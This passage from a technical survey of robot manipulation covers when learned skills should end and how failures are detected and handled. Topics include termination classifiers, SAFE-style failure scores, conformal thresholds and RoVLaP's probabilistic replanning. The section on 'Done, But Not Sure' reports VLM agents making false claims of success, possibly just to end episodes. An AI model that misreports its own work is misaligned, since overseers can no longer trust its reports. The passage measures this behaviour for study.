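T(s) = T₀(s) · [p(s) > 0.4],

where T₀ is the handwritten condition and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. This resembles the classical interruption rule, because p(s) is an estimate of what moving on is worth. But it only rejects endings with poor prospects and does not compare them with the value of continuing.

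| Success in placing the nut | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning only | 40% | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning, original condition | 45% | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning, poor endings rejected | 90% | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning, stable-grasp conditions written by a person | 90% | 85% |

The real robot made 20 attempts in each case, so the drop from 25% to 15% is only two attempts. The rise from 15% to 70% is too large to be chance, but it is evidence of better training, not of better detection at runtime. For each attempt, the policy ran in a simulated copy of the scene, and the real arm then replayed the recorded movements.

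A separate experiment in simulation tested whether, after training, cameras are good enough to detect when a skill should end. Replacing the handwritten termination conditions with a classifier that used only the robot's observations lowered success rates by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points on three tasks. On a fourth, assembling three pieces, success fell from 80.4% to 73.8%. A learned classifier therefore seems usable for ending a skill, even if it is unsafe as a reward for training one.

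### NS-VLA: a classifier and a gripper rule must agree

Another way to guard against classifier errors is to require agreement from a source with different weaknesses. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2026) turns an instruction into a fixed sequence of actions, such as picking up a bowl, placing it in a drawer and closing the drawer. A pointer marks the current action and advances only if a neural classifier labels the action complete and a symbolic rule about the gripper also holds. Each action also has a minimum duration.

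| Action | What the symbolic rule requires |
|---|---|
| Pick | The gripper has its command to close, and something keeps the fingers apart |
| Place | The gripper has held something during this action and has since opened |
| Open, close, push, turn on or off | Nothing, so the classifier decides alone |

The rule for picking would detect when the fingers close beside the cup instead of around it, even if the camera image looks like a successful grasp. It needs no training and doesn't depend on lighting or viewpoint.

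Zhu and colleagues compared the pointer's movements with milestones in the simulator. With the gripper rule, 68.2% of the pointer's advances matched a milestone that the robot reached within the next three chunks (short bursts of movement). Without the rule, only 23.2% did, so the classifier alone usually advanced the pointer far too early.

Yet the success rate was 40.6% with the rule and 39.0% without it, a difference of only eight episodes out of 500. This is possibly because the VLA always receives the full instruction along with the current action, so it can still follow the full instruction when the current action is wrong. Premature advances would presumably do more harm in a system whose skills receive only their own command.

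The gripper rule can also be satisfied after a mistake. A robot that picks up the wrong cup satisfies it. So does a robot that drops the cup on the way to the sink and then opens its fingers, because the gripper held something earlier in the placing action. In that case only the classifier can prevent the pointer from advancing. And since the pointer never moves back, the system cannot return to pick after a drop. On a real arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the VLA it was built on in 40, but this compares the complete system, including its additional training, so it is weak evidence about the rule itself.

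### Completing a task and reporting it

Most of these tests measure only whether the robot completed its task. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether the agent recognises that it has finished. Its benchmark has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. A VLM sees one first-person image per step and can navigate, interact with an object or end the episode with a report, such as "success" or "the lamp is on". It is not told whether an action worked. The completion score W is the share of episodes in which the goal is true at the end. The score B is the share in which the goal is true and the report is also correct.

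The simulator carries out each action, so the benchmark tests the planner's judgment, not a learned movement skill. Some models are much better at reaching the goal than at detecting that they have reached it.

| | Goal reached (W) | Goal reached and correctly reported (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

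Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but their B scores differ by 19.7 points. InternVL's main problem was overruns. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, it never made a report and usually kept navigating until its steps ran out. Models that reported correctly usually did so within two steps of reaching the goal, so waiting longer would not have helped much.

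A small gap between W and B can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, has a gap of only 4.1 points, but it made false reports in 69.9% of all episodes. The gap is small because the model rarely reached the goal, so there were few successes it could fail to report. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The models may have misjudged the scene or reported success only to end the episode. Either way, the effect on the rest of a plan is the same, because the skill has ended prematurely.

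Chen and colleagues then gave the models two extra signals, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. A real robot could get similar signals from its own controllers. With these signals, the share of episodes in which Gemini reached the goal rose by 13.9 points, and its B score rose by 13.0. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23.0 points, but it ran out of steps without a report more often, and its B score rose by only 0.9. InternVL ran into obstacles less often, but its share of episodes without a report stayed about the same. A robot with such a planner would still need a time limit or a separate detector to end its finished tasks.

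## SAFE: warning signals from inside the learned policy

Most of the monitors described so far judge a skill from the scene, but the policy itself may provide earlier evidence. To produce a movement, a VLA computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called features, which can differ depending on whether a run is going well or badly. The termination head in *SEES* uses such features to detect that a subtask is complete. *SAFE* (2025) uses them to predict that a run will fail.

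### How SAFE computes a failure score

A VLA usually predicts a chunk of movements, executes the first part, and then predicts again. At each prediction, SAFE takes the features from the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA converts them into movements, and combines them into one vector, eₜ.

In the simpler of two versions, a small network g turns each vector into a number, and a sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

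sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

If each of 20 uneventful steps contributes 0.05, the score reaches 1. If the cup then slips and each of the next five steps contributes 0.9, the score rises to 5.5. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. Both versions are tiny, train in about a minute, and add less than a millisecond to each prediction.

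The training data are recorded runs, each with one label for success or failure, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. At every step, training pushes the running total towards 0 if the run succeeded and towards t, the highest possible value, if it failed.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

*SAFE* tests the detector with three VLAs: OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST. The simulated tasks come from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, and SimplerEnv, which has four tasks for each of two robots. A real Franka arm attempted 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures recorded for each. Every experiment trains the detector on some of the tasks and tests it on others.

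In LIBERO, the simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs are always the longest, and a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. The comparison below avoids this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. It gives the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
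|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 78% | 87% | 64% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 77% | 77% | 59% |
| Distance to stored features (cosine) | 74% | 80% | 60% |
| LogpZO, a learned novelty score | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| RND, a learned novelty score | 66% | 62% | 46% |
| Highest uncertainty of any output token | 62% | 54% | 49% |

SAFE outperforms the much simpler distance measure by four points in simulation. This lead is not very reliable, because SAFE's results varied by 5 to 12 points depending on which tasks were unseen.

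The drop to 64% on the real robot is more important. *SAFE* attributes it to the greater variety of tasks, whose failures have less in common. In LIBERO, a failing π₀-FAST typically moves the arm into strange positions outside the camera's view, and the features of such runs cluster together whatever the task. Also, "unseen" tasks are those left out of the detector's training. The VLAs in the LIBERO tests had trained on LIBERO, so the tasks were probably familiar to the policy. A robot in a home kitchen may face tasks that are new to both the detector and the policy.

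The labels are another weakness. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE trains on the good grasp as an example of failure. Its formula also gives the earliest steps the most weight because each step is included in every later total, so in a run of 100 steps the first counts 100 times and the last counts once.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels differently. It requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful run. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and trains the network to give higher scores after that point than before it. On unseen LIBERO tasks, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm) from 78% to 83% with OpenVLA and from 80% to 89% with π₀. On a real arm working with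 cubes, balanced accuracy rose from 80% to 91%.

### Alarms before anything has gone wrong

People watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have intervened. SAFE often raised its alarm earlier. With π₀-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved.

Perhaps the features already showed that the VLA could not handle the scene. But an alarm before the failure may also be a false alarm in a run that later fails for another reason, and the usual scoring still counts such an alarm as correct. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares alarm times with the simulator's record of when each failure began. On two sets of tasks, 29% to 38% of the alarms from a monitor without named features came too early, compared with 7% to 21% for a monitor using features that correspond to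 named concepts.

Early alarms are also difficult for a symbolic planner to use. If the cup is still on the table and the gripper is empty, every predicate has its expected value, so replanning will probably produce the same plan.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A running total rises even when a run is going well, so SAFE's threshold has to rise too. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using successful runs that the detector did not train on. The simplified example below shows the steps with three checks per run.

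1. Take the average score of some successful runs at each check. Suppose it is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30.
2. Take n = 9 other successful runs. For each, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds the average at any check. Suppose the results, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.22.
3. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate α, here 20%, and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives k = 8.
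4. Take the k-th smallest excess, 0.14, and add it to the averages. The thresholds are 0.24, 0.34 and 0.44.

A new run with scores of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 triggers an alarm at the third check. A score of 0.30 at the first check would also trigger one, although the same score is normal later. SAFE's actual method works the same way, except that the margin above the average can also change during the run.

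The formula follows from an argument about ranks. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the nine, its excess is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the eighth-smallest of the nine values only if it lands in one of the top two places, which has a 20% chance of happening. This holds however good the score is, so a low alarm rate on successful runs doesn't show that the score can detect failures. A useless score would trigger few alarms on successful and failed runs alike.

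A strict target needs more calibration runs. For α = 5%, nine runs give k = 10, but there is no tenth value, so at least 19 runs are needed. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of nine runs, the real false-alarm rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

### When the scene changes

The argument about ranks fails if new runs differ from the calibration runs. Suppose glass cups raise every score in the example by 0.10, even when the robot succeeds. With that increase, seven of the nine calibration runs would have crossed the threshold, so a monitor designed to give false alarms in 20% of successful runs would give them in most. If a different change lowered the scores by 0.10, the failing run that reached 0.50 would reach only 0.40, and the monitor would miss it. A policy is more likely to fail in an unfamiliar scene, so the guarantee is lost where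 an alarm would be most useful.

The experiments in *SAFE* show part of this effect. When thresholds were set using seen tasks, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed close to the target in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

A threshold that varies over time can also be wrong for the robot's current step. If clutter slows the robot down, its score halfway through a reach would be compared with a threshold meant for the grasp. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason, but its guarantee still covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a calibration method that does not certify a target if the data cannot support it. On unseen tasks, this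 method met its targets far more often than SAFE's method did, though without a formal guarantee.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to make the calibration runs more like the robot's later runs. They add distracting objects to a scene, reword the instruction, or do both, and rerun the unchanged VLA. They use the new runs to help train the detector and set its threshold. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine settings of α. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught.

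| | SAFE | SAFECAST | An alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π₀, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, but with π₀ on the real robot, both did worse than a monitor that always raises an alarm. Such a monitor gets a high F1 score when most runs fail, because F1 doesn't count the successful runs in which a monitor correctly stays silent. Still, the last column shows that some of these scores mean little on their own. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may fail under changes that their extra runs didn't cover.

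### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

SAFE needs failed runs for training, and these can be expensive or dangerous to collect. FAIL-Detect, the system in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns only from successful runs. It scores how far out-of-distribution the current situation is and compares the score with a conformal threshold.

RND, one of FAIL-Detect's best scores, trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. The copy is accurate for situations similar to the training data and poor for others, so the copying error indicates novelty. LogpZO, another of the best, uses a generative model to estimate how probable a situation is. Across the scores it tested, FAIL-Detect's best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation. RND and LogpZO did much worse in SAFE's tests on unseen tasks, although those tests used modified versions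 of both.

A more basic limitation of a novelty score is that it detects unfamiliar situations, which can have little to do with whether the policy will succeed. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested detectors of this kind on a task in which two simulated robots close a box. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared the robot's observations with those from earlier successes raised an alarm in every one of these successful runs, although they had raised false alarms in at most 5% of successes with familiar boxes.

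The opposite error is also common. *EqC* (2026) notes that robots often fail in ordinary scenes because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small control errors add up. Novelty may work better as one clue among several. *VLA-Scope* (2026) estimates what kind of unfamiliar situation the robot is in and combines this estimate with the VLA's movements and internal features to predict failure.

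### Sentinel: erratic movements and steady mistakes

Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues first published in 2024, also needs no failed runs, but it looks for two specific kinds of failure. One detector, STAC, checks whether successive action predictions agree, and the other uses a VLM to judge whether the robot is making progress.

Suppose a policy predicts 16 movements, executes eight and predicts another 16. The last eight movements of the old prediction cover the same period as the first eight of the new one, and in a normal run they should roughly agree. Comparing a single pair of predictions can be misleading, because a policy may have two good ways around an obstacle and pick a different one each time. STAC therefore draws many predictions at each point, measures how much the old and new sets differ over the period they share, and adds up these differences over the run. It sets its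 threshold using successful runs.

A policy that steadily puts an object in the wrong place passes this test. To catch such cases, the VLM receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia considers acceptable because steady mistakes are usually less urgent than erratic movements. Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm.

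| | Closing a box: failures caught | Closing a box: successes without an alarm | Pushing a real chair: failures caught | Pushing a real chair: successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 94% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4o with video | 77% | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Sentinel (both) | 100% | 87% | 100% | 90% |

Agia chose the box test to produce erratic failures, and the VLM did more harm than good there, raising the detection rate by one percentage point but lowering the share of successful runs that raised no alarm by seven. In a separate test dominated by steady mistakes, STAC caught only 44% of failures, while Sentinel caught 93%. The chair results come from ten successes and ten failures, and STAC's threshold was set from ten successful runs. With so few runs, even setting the threshold at the highest observed score can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most about 9%, which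 is above the intended 5%.

The VLM needed the video, because with a single image GPT-4o raised a false alarm in every successful run. Repeated questions also remain a risk. Park and colleagues tested a smaller VLM that checked the run frame by frame and counted it as failed after one negative answer. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 84% for their detector based on the VLA's features. Each check took 2.3 seconds, compared with one millisecond for the detector.

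### Faster checks and earlier warnings

Drawing many predictions from a large VLA is slow. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports 67 milliseconds for one prediction from the VLA π₀.₅ and 224 milliseconds with STAC.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares only the single predictions that the robot already makes. It divides the disagreement between them by the robot's speed, because a centimetre of error matters more during a slow, precise movement, and averages the result over time so that one brief disagreement doesn't trigger an alarm. A second score measures how far the VLA's last-layer features are from their average in the training data. The two scores together add one to three milliseconds and need no data from failed runs.

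The consistency check worked well when a failing robot made jerky movements. The feature score was often better when the robot repeated the same failed attempt or fell back on a default movement. On a kitchen task with π₀.₅, for example, the consistency check scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the feature score only 0.62. On a drawer task with another VLA, the feature score was higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.83 for the consistency check. Combining the two methods was not always best, but it avoided most of the very poor results.

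ReAP is designed to warn before the robot moves. One network estimates the current risk from camera images. A second takes the VLA's proposed movements, predicts how the first network's internal description of the scene will change, and estimates the risk in that predicted state. If the gripper is heading for the rim of a cup, the second network may estimate a high risk even though the current image looks fine.

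| | SAFE: balanced accuracy | SAFE: time of alarm | ReAP: balanced accuracy | ReAP: time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 69% | 64% | 77% | 33% |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 87% | 38% | 87% | 40% |
| π₀.₅, RoboTwin | 67% | 61% | 79% | 31% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 56% | 72% | 78% | 59% |

Alarm time is the average share of a failed run that had passed when the alarm sounded, counting a missed failure as 100%. SAFE here is the running-total version. ReAP was more accurate and raised the alarm earlier in three of the four settings, and had no advantage in the fourth. The proposed movements matter, since the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues gave it movements from a different run of the same task.

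However, rankings from different papers should not be combined. Park and colleagues measured 82% for SAFE with OpenVLA on seen LIBERO-10 tasks, compared with 69% in this table, but the two groups used different data splits and calibration settings.

### Comparing the warning with the plan

A symbolic check and a policy monitor sometimes detect the same failure. In two examples from *SAFE*, the VLA missed the grasp and went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. SAFE raised an alarm, and a check of holding(cup) would have too.

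They differ when the policy smoothly does the wrong thing, as when the robot in the earlier example picks up the wrong cup. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such errors, including when a policy ignores its instruction or confidently stops. SAFE might catch the error if it was trained on similar failures. An effect check like those in ConditionNET addresses it directly.

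The planner may also choose the wrong step. If its symbolic state is out of date, it may instruct the robot to put away a cup that the person still needs. If the VLA follows that instruction perfectly, a low failure score is correct. A policy monitor evaluates the skill against its instruction, so it cannot detect that the instruction was a mistake.

Symbolic checks miss the rim grip described earlier and any jerky movement that has not yet changed a predicate. But a false predicate shows the planner what to repair, whereas SAFE's score doesn't show whether the cup fell, the gripper jammed or the VLA misread the instruction.

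If the robot stops whenever either the policy monitor or the predicate check raises an alarm, two false-alarm rates of 5% can combine to as much as 10%. To limit this, the policy monitor could run all the time, with its alarm triggering a predicate check instead of a replan. The robot would still need a check at the end of each skill to catch mistakes that the policy carries out smoothly. If the check triggered by an alarm finds every predicate as expected, the robot must decide whether to trust that result, since the policy may be about to fail or a VLM may have misread the scene.

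The published accuracy figures do not settle how much such alarms would help. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on a real robot without letting them change its movements, and SAFE's experiments also ran without intervention. An alarm halfway through a failed run counts as a success in these tests even if the cup is already broken. To a planner, it is useful only if the robot can still do something about the failure. (Conformal prediction can also help with that decision, by producing a set of plausible actions that shows when a robot should ask a person.)

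## RoVLaP: replanning when the reading of the world is itself uncertain

A VLM's answer to whether the robot is holding a book may switch from yes to no between camera images, even though the scene hasn't changed. A monitor that compares observed predicates with expected ones then reports a discrepancy, and a relevance check like Shakey's won't filter it out if the rest of the plan needs holding(book). The robot abandons a good plan and makes a new one for a situation that doesn't exist. If the answer switches back on the next image, the robot replans again.

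### The cost of a needless replan

In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) tested a system that, like PLanAR, uses a VLM to check each action's preconditions and effects, and a classical planner to compute the plan. After any mismatch, the VLM relabels every predicate as true or false and the robot replans.

On simulated household tasks, one episode can require 120 readings, and a single error can prevent success. Even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on some predicates, such as whether a container is open. The system solved 5% of the household tasks on average, even though the simulator supplied the predicates for objects out of view. It solved 46% of block-stacking tasks, where the readings were more accurate.

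A new plan based on a misreading can be worse than the old one. If the VLM wrongly reports a precondition as false, the planner may find no plan at all. If it wrongly reports one as true, the robot may repeatedly attempt an impossible action, such as opening a window that is already open.

Even a harmless replan takes time, because the VLM has to answer a question about every predicate before the planner starts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate how many false alarms a robot can afford when each alarm stops the run and resets the scene. In simplified form, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

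p/(1 − p) × (average cost saved per failed run) / (cost of a false alarm),

where p is the share of runs that fail. If 10% of runs fail, early stopping saves 0.2 units per failed run and a false alarm costs 1 unit, the limit is 2.2%. In their simulations, even a detector that caught every failure immediately could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%. Replanning is usually cheaper than a reset. If a false alarm cost a tenth as much and the savings stayed the same, the limit in the example would rise to 22%.

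### Adding up the readings

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, by Azran, Navat and Keren, presents RoVLaP (Robust Vision-Language Planning), a system that tracks the VLM's uncertainty. For each predicate, the VLM receives a question such as "Is the cabinet currently open?" and may answer yes, no or unknown. RoVLaP computes a reading from the probabilities the VLM assigns to these answers. If "unknown" is the most probable, the reading is 0.5. Otherwise, the reading is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

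The robot stores a probability for each predicate, called its belief, and updates it by adding the log-odds of each new reading to the log-odds of the belief. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). An "unknown" is a reading of 0.5, which has log-odds of 0, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

| Reading of holding(book) | Log-odds of the reading | Running total | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
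| None yet | | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | +1.39 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | +1.39 | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 1.93 | 0.87 |

In RoVLaP, the last reading lowers the belief only from 0.94 to 0.87, so with a threshold of 0.8, for example, the robot carries on. Under a true-or-false comparison, the same reading would have counted as losing the book, and the robot would have replanned.

### One plan for several possible states

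A planner needs complete states, so RoVLaP multiplies the probabilities of the separate predicates to get the probability of each state. Suppose holding(book) has a probability of 0.7 and open(cabinet) has 0.9. The state in which both are true has a probability of 0.63. The state in which the cabinet is open but the robot isn't holding the book has 0.27, and the two states with a closed cabinet have 0.07 and 0.03. RoVLaP takes the smallest set of likely states whose total probability reaches a threshold θ. For θ = 0.85, the first two states are enough, with a total of 0.90. The plan may assume that the cabinet is open, but it has to work whether or not the robot is holding the book.

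Multiplying the predicates' probabilities treats the predicates as independent, which they often aren't. RoVLaP partly corrects for this by ruling out combinations that the planning domain makes impossible, such as an object in two places at once.

Twenty predicates allow more than a million states, so the program doesn't list them all. It starts with the most likely state, flips one predicate at a time, and always continues from the most probable state it has not yet processed. Azran, Navat and Keren prove that this produces the possible states in order of probability. Azran and Keren (2026) tested the same search on three sets of tasks in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*. The median number of states it visited stayed below 160 even at a threshold of 0.99, though the worst case is still exponential.

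A conformant planner then looks for a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set. In the earlier example, the robot has to shelve a book it only seems to be holding. RoVLaP has the robot put the book down at the shelf in case it is holding it, then go to the book, grasp it and place it on the shelf. If the robot was already holding the book, it takes the book off the shelf and puts it back, which wastes some time but still completes the task.

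This plan is possible only because placing with an empty gripper has no effect in that planning domain. In the cup plan, however, place(cup, sink) requires holding(cup), and pick(cup) requires an empty gripper. If the set contained one state with the cup in the gripper and one without, neither action would be allowed in both states, so no conformant plan could begin with either. When RoVLaP finds no plan for the full set, it searches for the highest threshold at which one exists, which gives up some protection.

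The robot could also look more closely before deciding what to do. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that labels each predicate as known to be true, known to be false or unknown, and can plan actions to gather information, such as looking into a cup from above to see whether it is empty. The planner handles missing information well, but it treats every observation as correct and replans whenever it doesn't observe an action's expected effect, so a misreading can cause a needless replan. RoVLaP allows for misreadings but doesn't yet plan observations.

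### Three reasons to replan

RoVLaP's first trigger for replanning is a plan that has become improbable. After each action, the robot takes a new image and updates its belief. It then works out what the states in its planning set should have become after the actions so far and adds up their current probabilities. If the total is below θ, it replans. This check catches plans whose assumptions have gradually become unlikely, and usually only persistent or very confident contrary readings trigger it.

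How persistent they must be depends on how far the total belief exceeds the threshold. RoVLaP uses the smallest set of states that reaches the threshold, so this margin is often small. With a threshold of 0.9, the average total in Azran and Keren's tests was 0.91 on two of the three sets of tasks. In the book example, a threshold of 0.9 would have caused a replan when the belief fell to 0.87. The new set would have included the state without the book, so the next plan would have covered both possibilities, and later changes in that predicate would have mattered much less.

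Before each action, the robot also checks that the action is safe, meaning that its preconditions hold in every state in the set, and replans if it isn't. Azran, Navat and Keren intend this for cases where the VLM is confident at first but becomes less certain as the robot approaches. For instance, a cabinet may look open from across the room, but close up the VLM is unsure. The set should then include a state in which the cabinet is closed, so putting something inside is no longer safe. This works only if the robot recomputes the set as its belief changes, because every action in the plan was safe in the original set. The published algorithm appears to check the original set.

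The last trigger covers errors that neither of these tests has caught. If the robot reaches the end of the plan and its belief that the goal is true is still below θ, it makes another plan. This is similar to the final goal check in PLanAR, except that a single "yes" from the VLM may not be enough to end the task.

The published algorithm also has no step that adds an action's effects to the belief. If a program followed it literally, a robot that had just picked up the book would still count earlier images of the book on the table as evidence that it wasn't holding the book. The first trigger could then go off after a successful action. The robot rarely replanned in the experiments, so the actual program presumably deals with this.

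### When the true state is in the set

A plan that works from every state in the set works from the true state if the true state is in the set. Azran, Navat and Keren give a sufficient condition for this, which is that the errors of all the predicates add up to less than θ. A predicate's error is the distance between the belief and the truth, so a belief of 0.94 in a true predicate has an error of 0.06.

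If the errors add up to δ, the true state has a probability of at least 1 − δ. The states outside the set have a total probability of at most 1 − θ. If the true state were outside the set, 1 − δ would be at most 1 − θ, so δ would be at least θ.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of predicates grows. With 20 predicates, errors of 0.02 each sum to 0.4, and the guarantee holds for θ = 0.9. If the errors are 0.05 each, they sum to 1.0 and the guarantee no longer applies, although the true state may still be in the set. In Azran and Keren's tests with GPT-4.1 and a threshold of 0.9, the set contained the true state in 93% of block scenes, 86% of household scenes and 78% of grocery scenes. They had first adjusted the VLM's probabilities using held-out examples. With one small open model, the set contained the true state in only 44% of block scenes.

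A second result is that repeated observations of an unchanging scene eventually make the error small enough, assuming the VLM is persistently better than chance on what it can see. Suppose every reading gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.6, and each of 20 predicates is visible in at least half of the images. For θ = 0.9, the formula in the proof then requires 16 images. If the correct answer always gets a probability of at least 0.8, it requires five.

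The assumption is strict because it applies to every reading. If the robot is holding the book, the reading of 0.3 in the example violates it. Under this assumption, a true-or-false system would also read every visible predicate correctly, since the correct answer always has the higher probability. The result therefore shows that pooling can turn weak but correct readings into a confident estimate, but it doesn't cover the misreadings that pooling is supposed to correct. A version for a VLM that is right on average and makes independent errors would be more useful, though it could presumably guarantee success only with high probability.

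### Household tasks in simulation

Azran, Navat and Keren tested RoVLaP on ViPlan's household tasks, but removed the extra information about hidden objects. They compared it with true-or-false grounding and with a VLM that writes the plan itself and revises it before every action. All three methods used GPT-4.1.

| | VLM writes the plan | True-or-false grounding | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simple tasks | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
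| Success, medium tasks | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Success, hard tasks | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Planner calls per run, simple | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Planner calls per run, medium | 15.0 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Planner calls per run, hard | 17.4 | 10.3 | 1.9 |

The robot replanned about once every two actions with true-or-false grounding, compared with about once every seven actions on medium and hard tasks with RoVLaP.

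The test was small, covering eight groups of tasks such as sorting books and packing food. The percentages are consistent with 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard runs. If those counts are right, RoVLaP succeeded in 27 of 38 runs and true-or-false grounding in 9, which is too large a difference to be chance. RoVLaP's lead over the VLM planner on hard tasks would be six runs to three, which could easily be chance.

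The benchmark has 25 tasks at each level. Azran, Navat and Keren left some out because the conformant planner sometimes hung without returning a plan or an error. They excluded tasks based on whether the planner could run, not on the results, so the comparison is fair for the tasks that remain. But the planner is part of RoVLaP, so a kitchen robot using RoVLaP would fail on tasks where the planner hangs. If each run was a separate task, counting the excluded tasks as failures would give RoVLaP a success rate of 27 out of 75, or 36%.

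### Better plans or better triggers?

RoVLaP changes both the plan and the monitor, so this comparison doesn't show that the three triggers alone caused the gain. The two systems started with a valid plan equally often, in 50% of runs on medium tasks and 22.2% on hard tasks, so the difference in success on these tasks must have arisen largely after the first plan.

If the run counts above are right, seven medium runs with true-or-false grounding started with a valid plan, but only three medium runs succeeded. On hard tasks, two runs started with a valid plan and none succeeded. At least six runs therefore failed despite a valid first plan. Misreadings may have made the robot abandon those plans, which is the problem the triggers address. But actions in this simulator also fail at random, so some of the replans were probably necessary.

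Azran and Keren tested the plans without the triggers. They compared planning from the single most likely state with planning from the largest set of likely states for which the planner found a plan. A plan counted as successful if it reached the goal from the true state. Planning from the set raised success from 16.7% to 32.6% on 1,200 block problems and from 70.7% to 80.0% on 600 grocery problems. Part of RoVLaP's advantage therefore probably comes from its plans. Measuring the effect of the triggers would require running the same plans with each monitor.

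### Believing a real change too late

Pooling makes an estimate slow to change, as researchers already knew from robot mapping. Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, add log-odds in the same way to record whether each small cube of space is occupied. They point out that if a robot has observed a cube as free k times, it needs at least k contrary readings of equal strength before the map shows the cube as occupied.

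Suppose a robot has read holding(book) as 0.8 ten times and then drops the book. If each new reading is 0.2, the belief takes ten readings to fall back to 0.5. With θ = 0.9 and a plan that depends on holding the book, the improbable-plan trigger fires at the ninth. RoVLaP takes one reading per action, and its runs lasted only 6 to 13 actions on average, so the task might be over by then. The check for unsafe actions is also late because it uses the same belief. A true-or-false check would detect the drop in the first image the VLM read correctly.

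Hornung and colleagues limit the delay by capping the log-odds. If the belief in holding(book) were capped at 0.95, three readings of 0.2 would bring it below 0.5, however long the robot had been carrying the book. But the cap also prevents the robot from becoming certain of anything. With 20 independent predicates capped at 0.95, even the most likely state has a probability of at most 36%, so the plan has to cover a larger set of states and is harder to find. Another option is to give older evidence less weight. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which monitors a driving model, tests a rule of this kind on true-or-false verdicts. One version raises an alarm if the current and previous steps both look wrong, or if the current step looks fine but the three before it did not.

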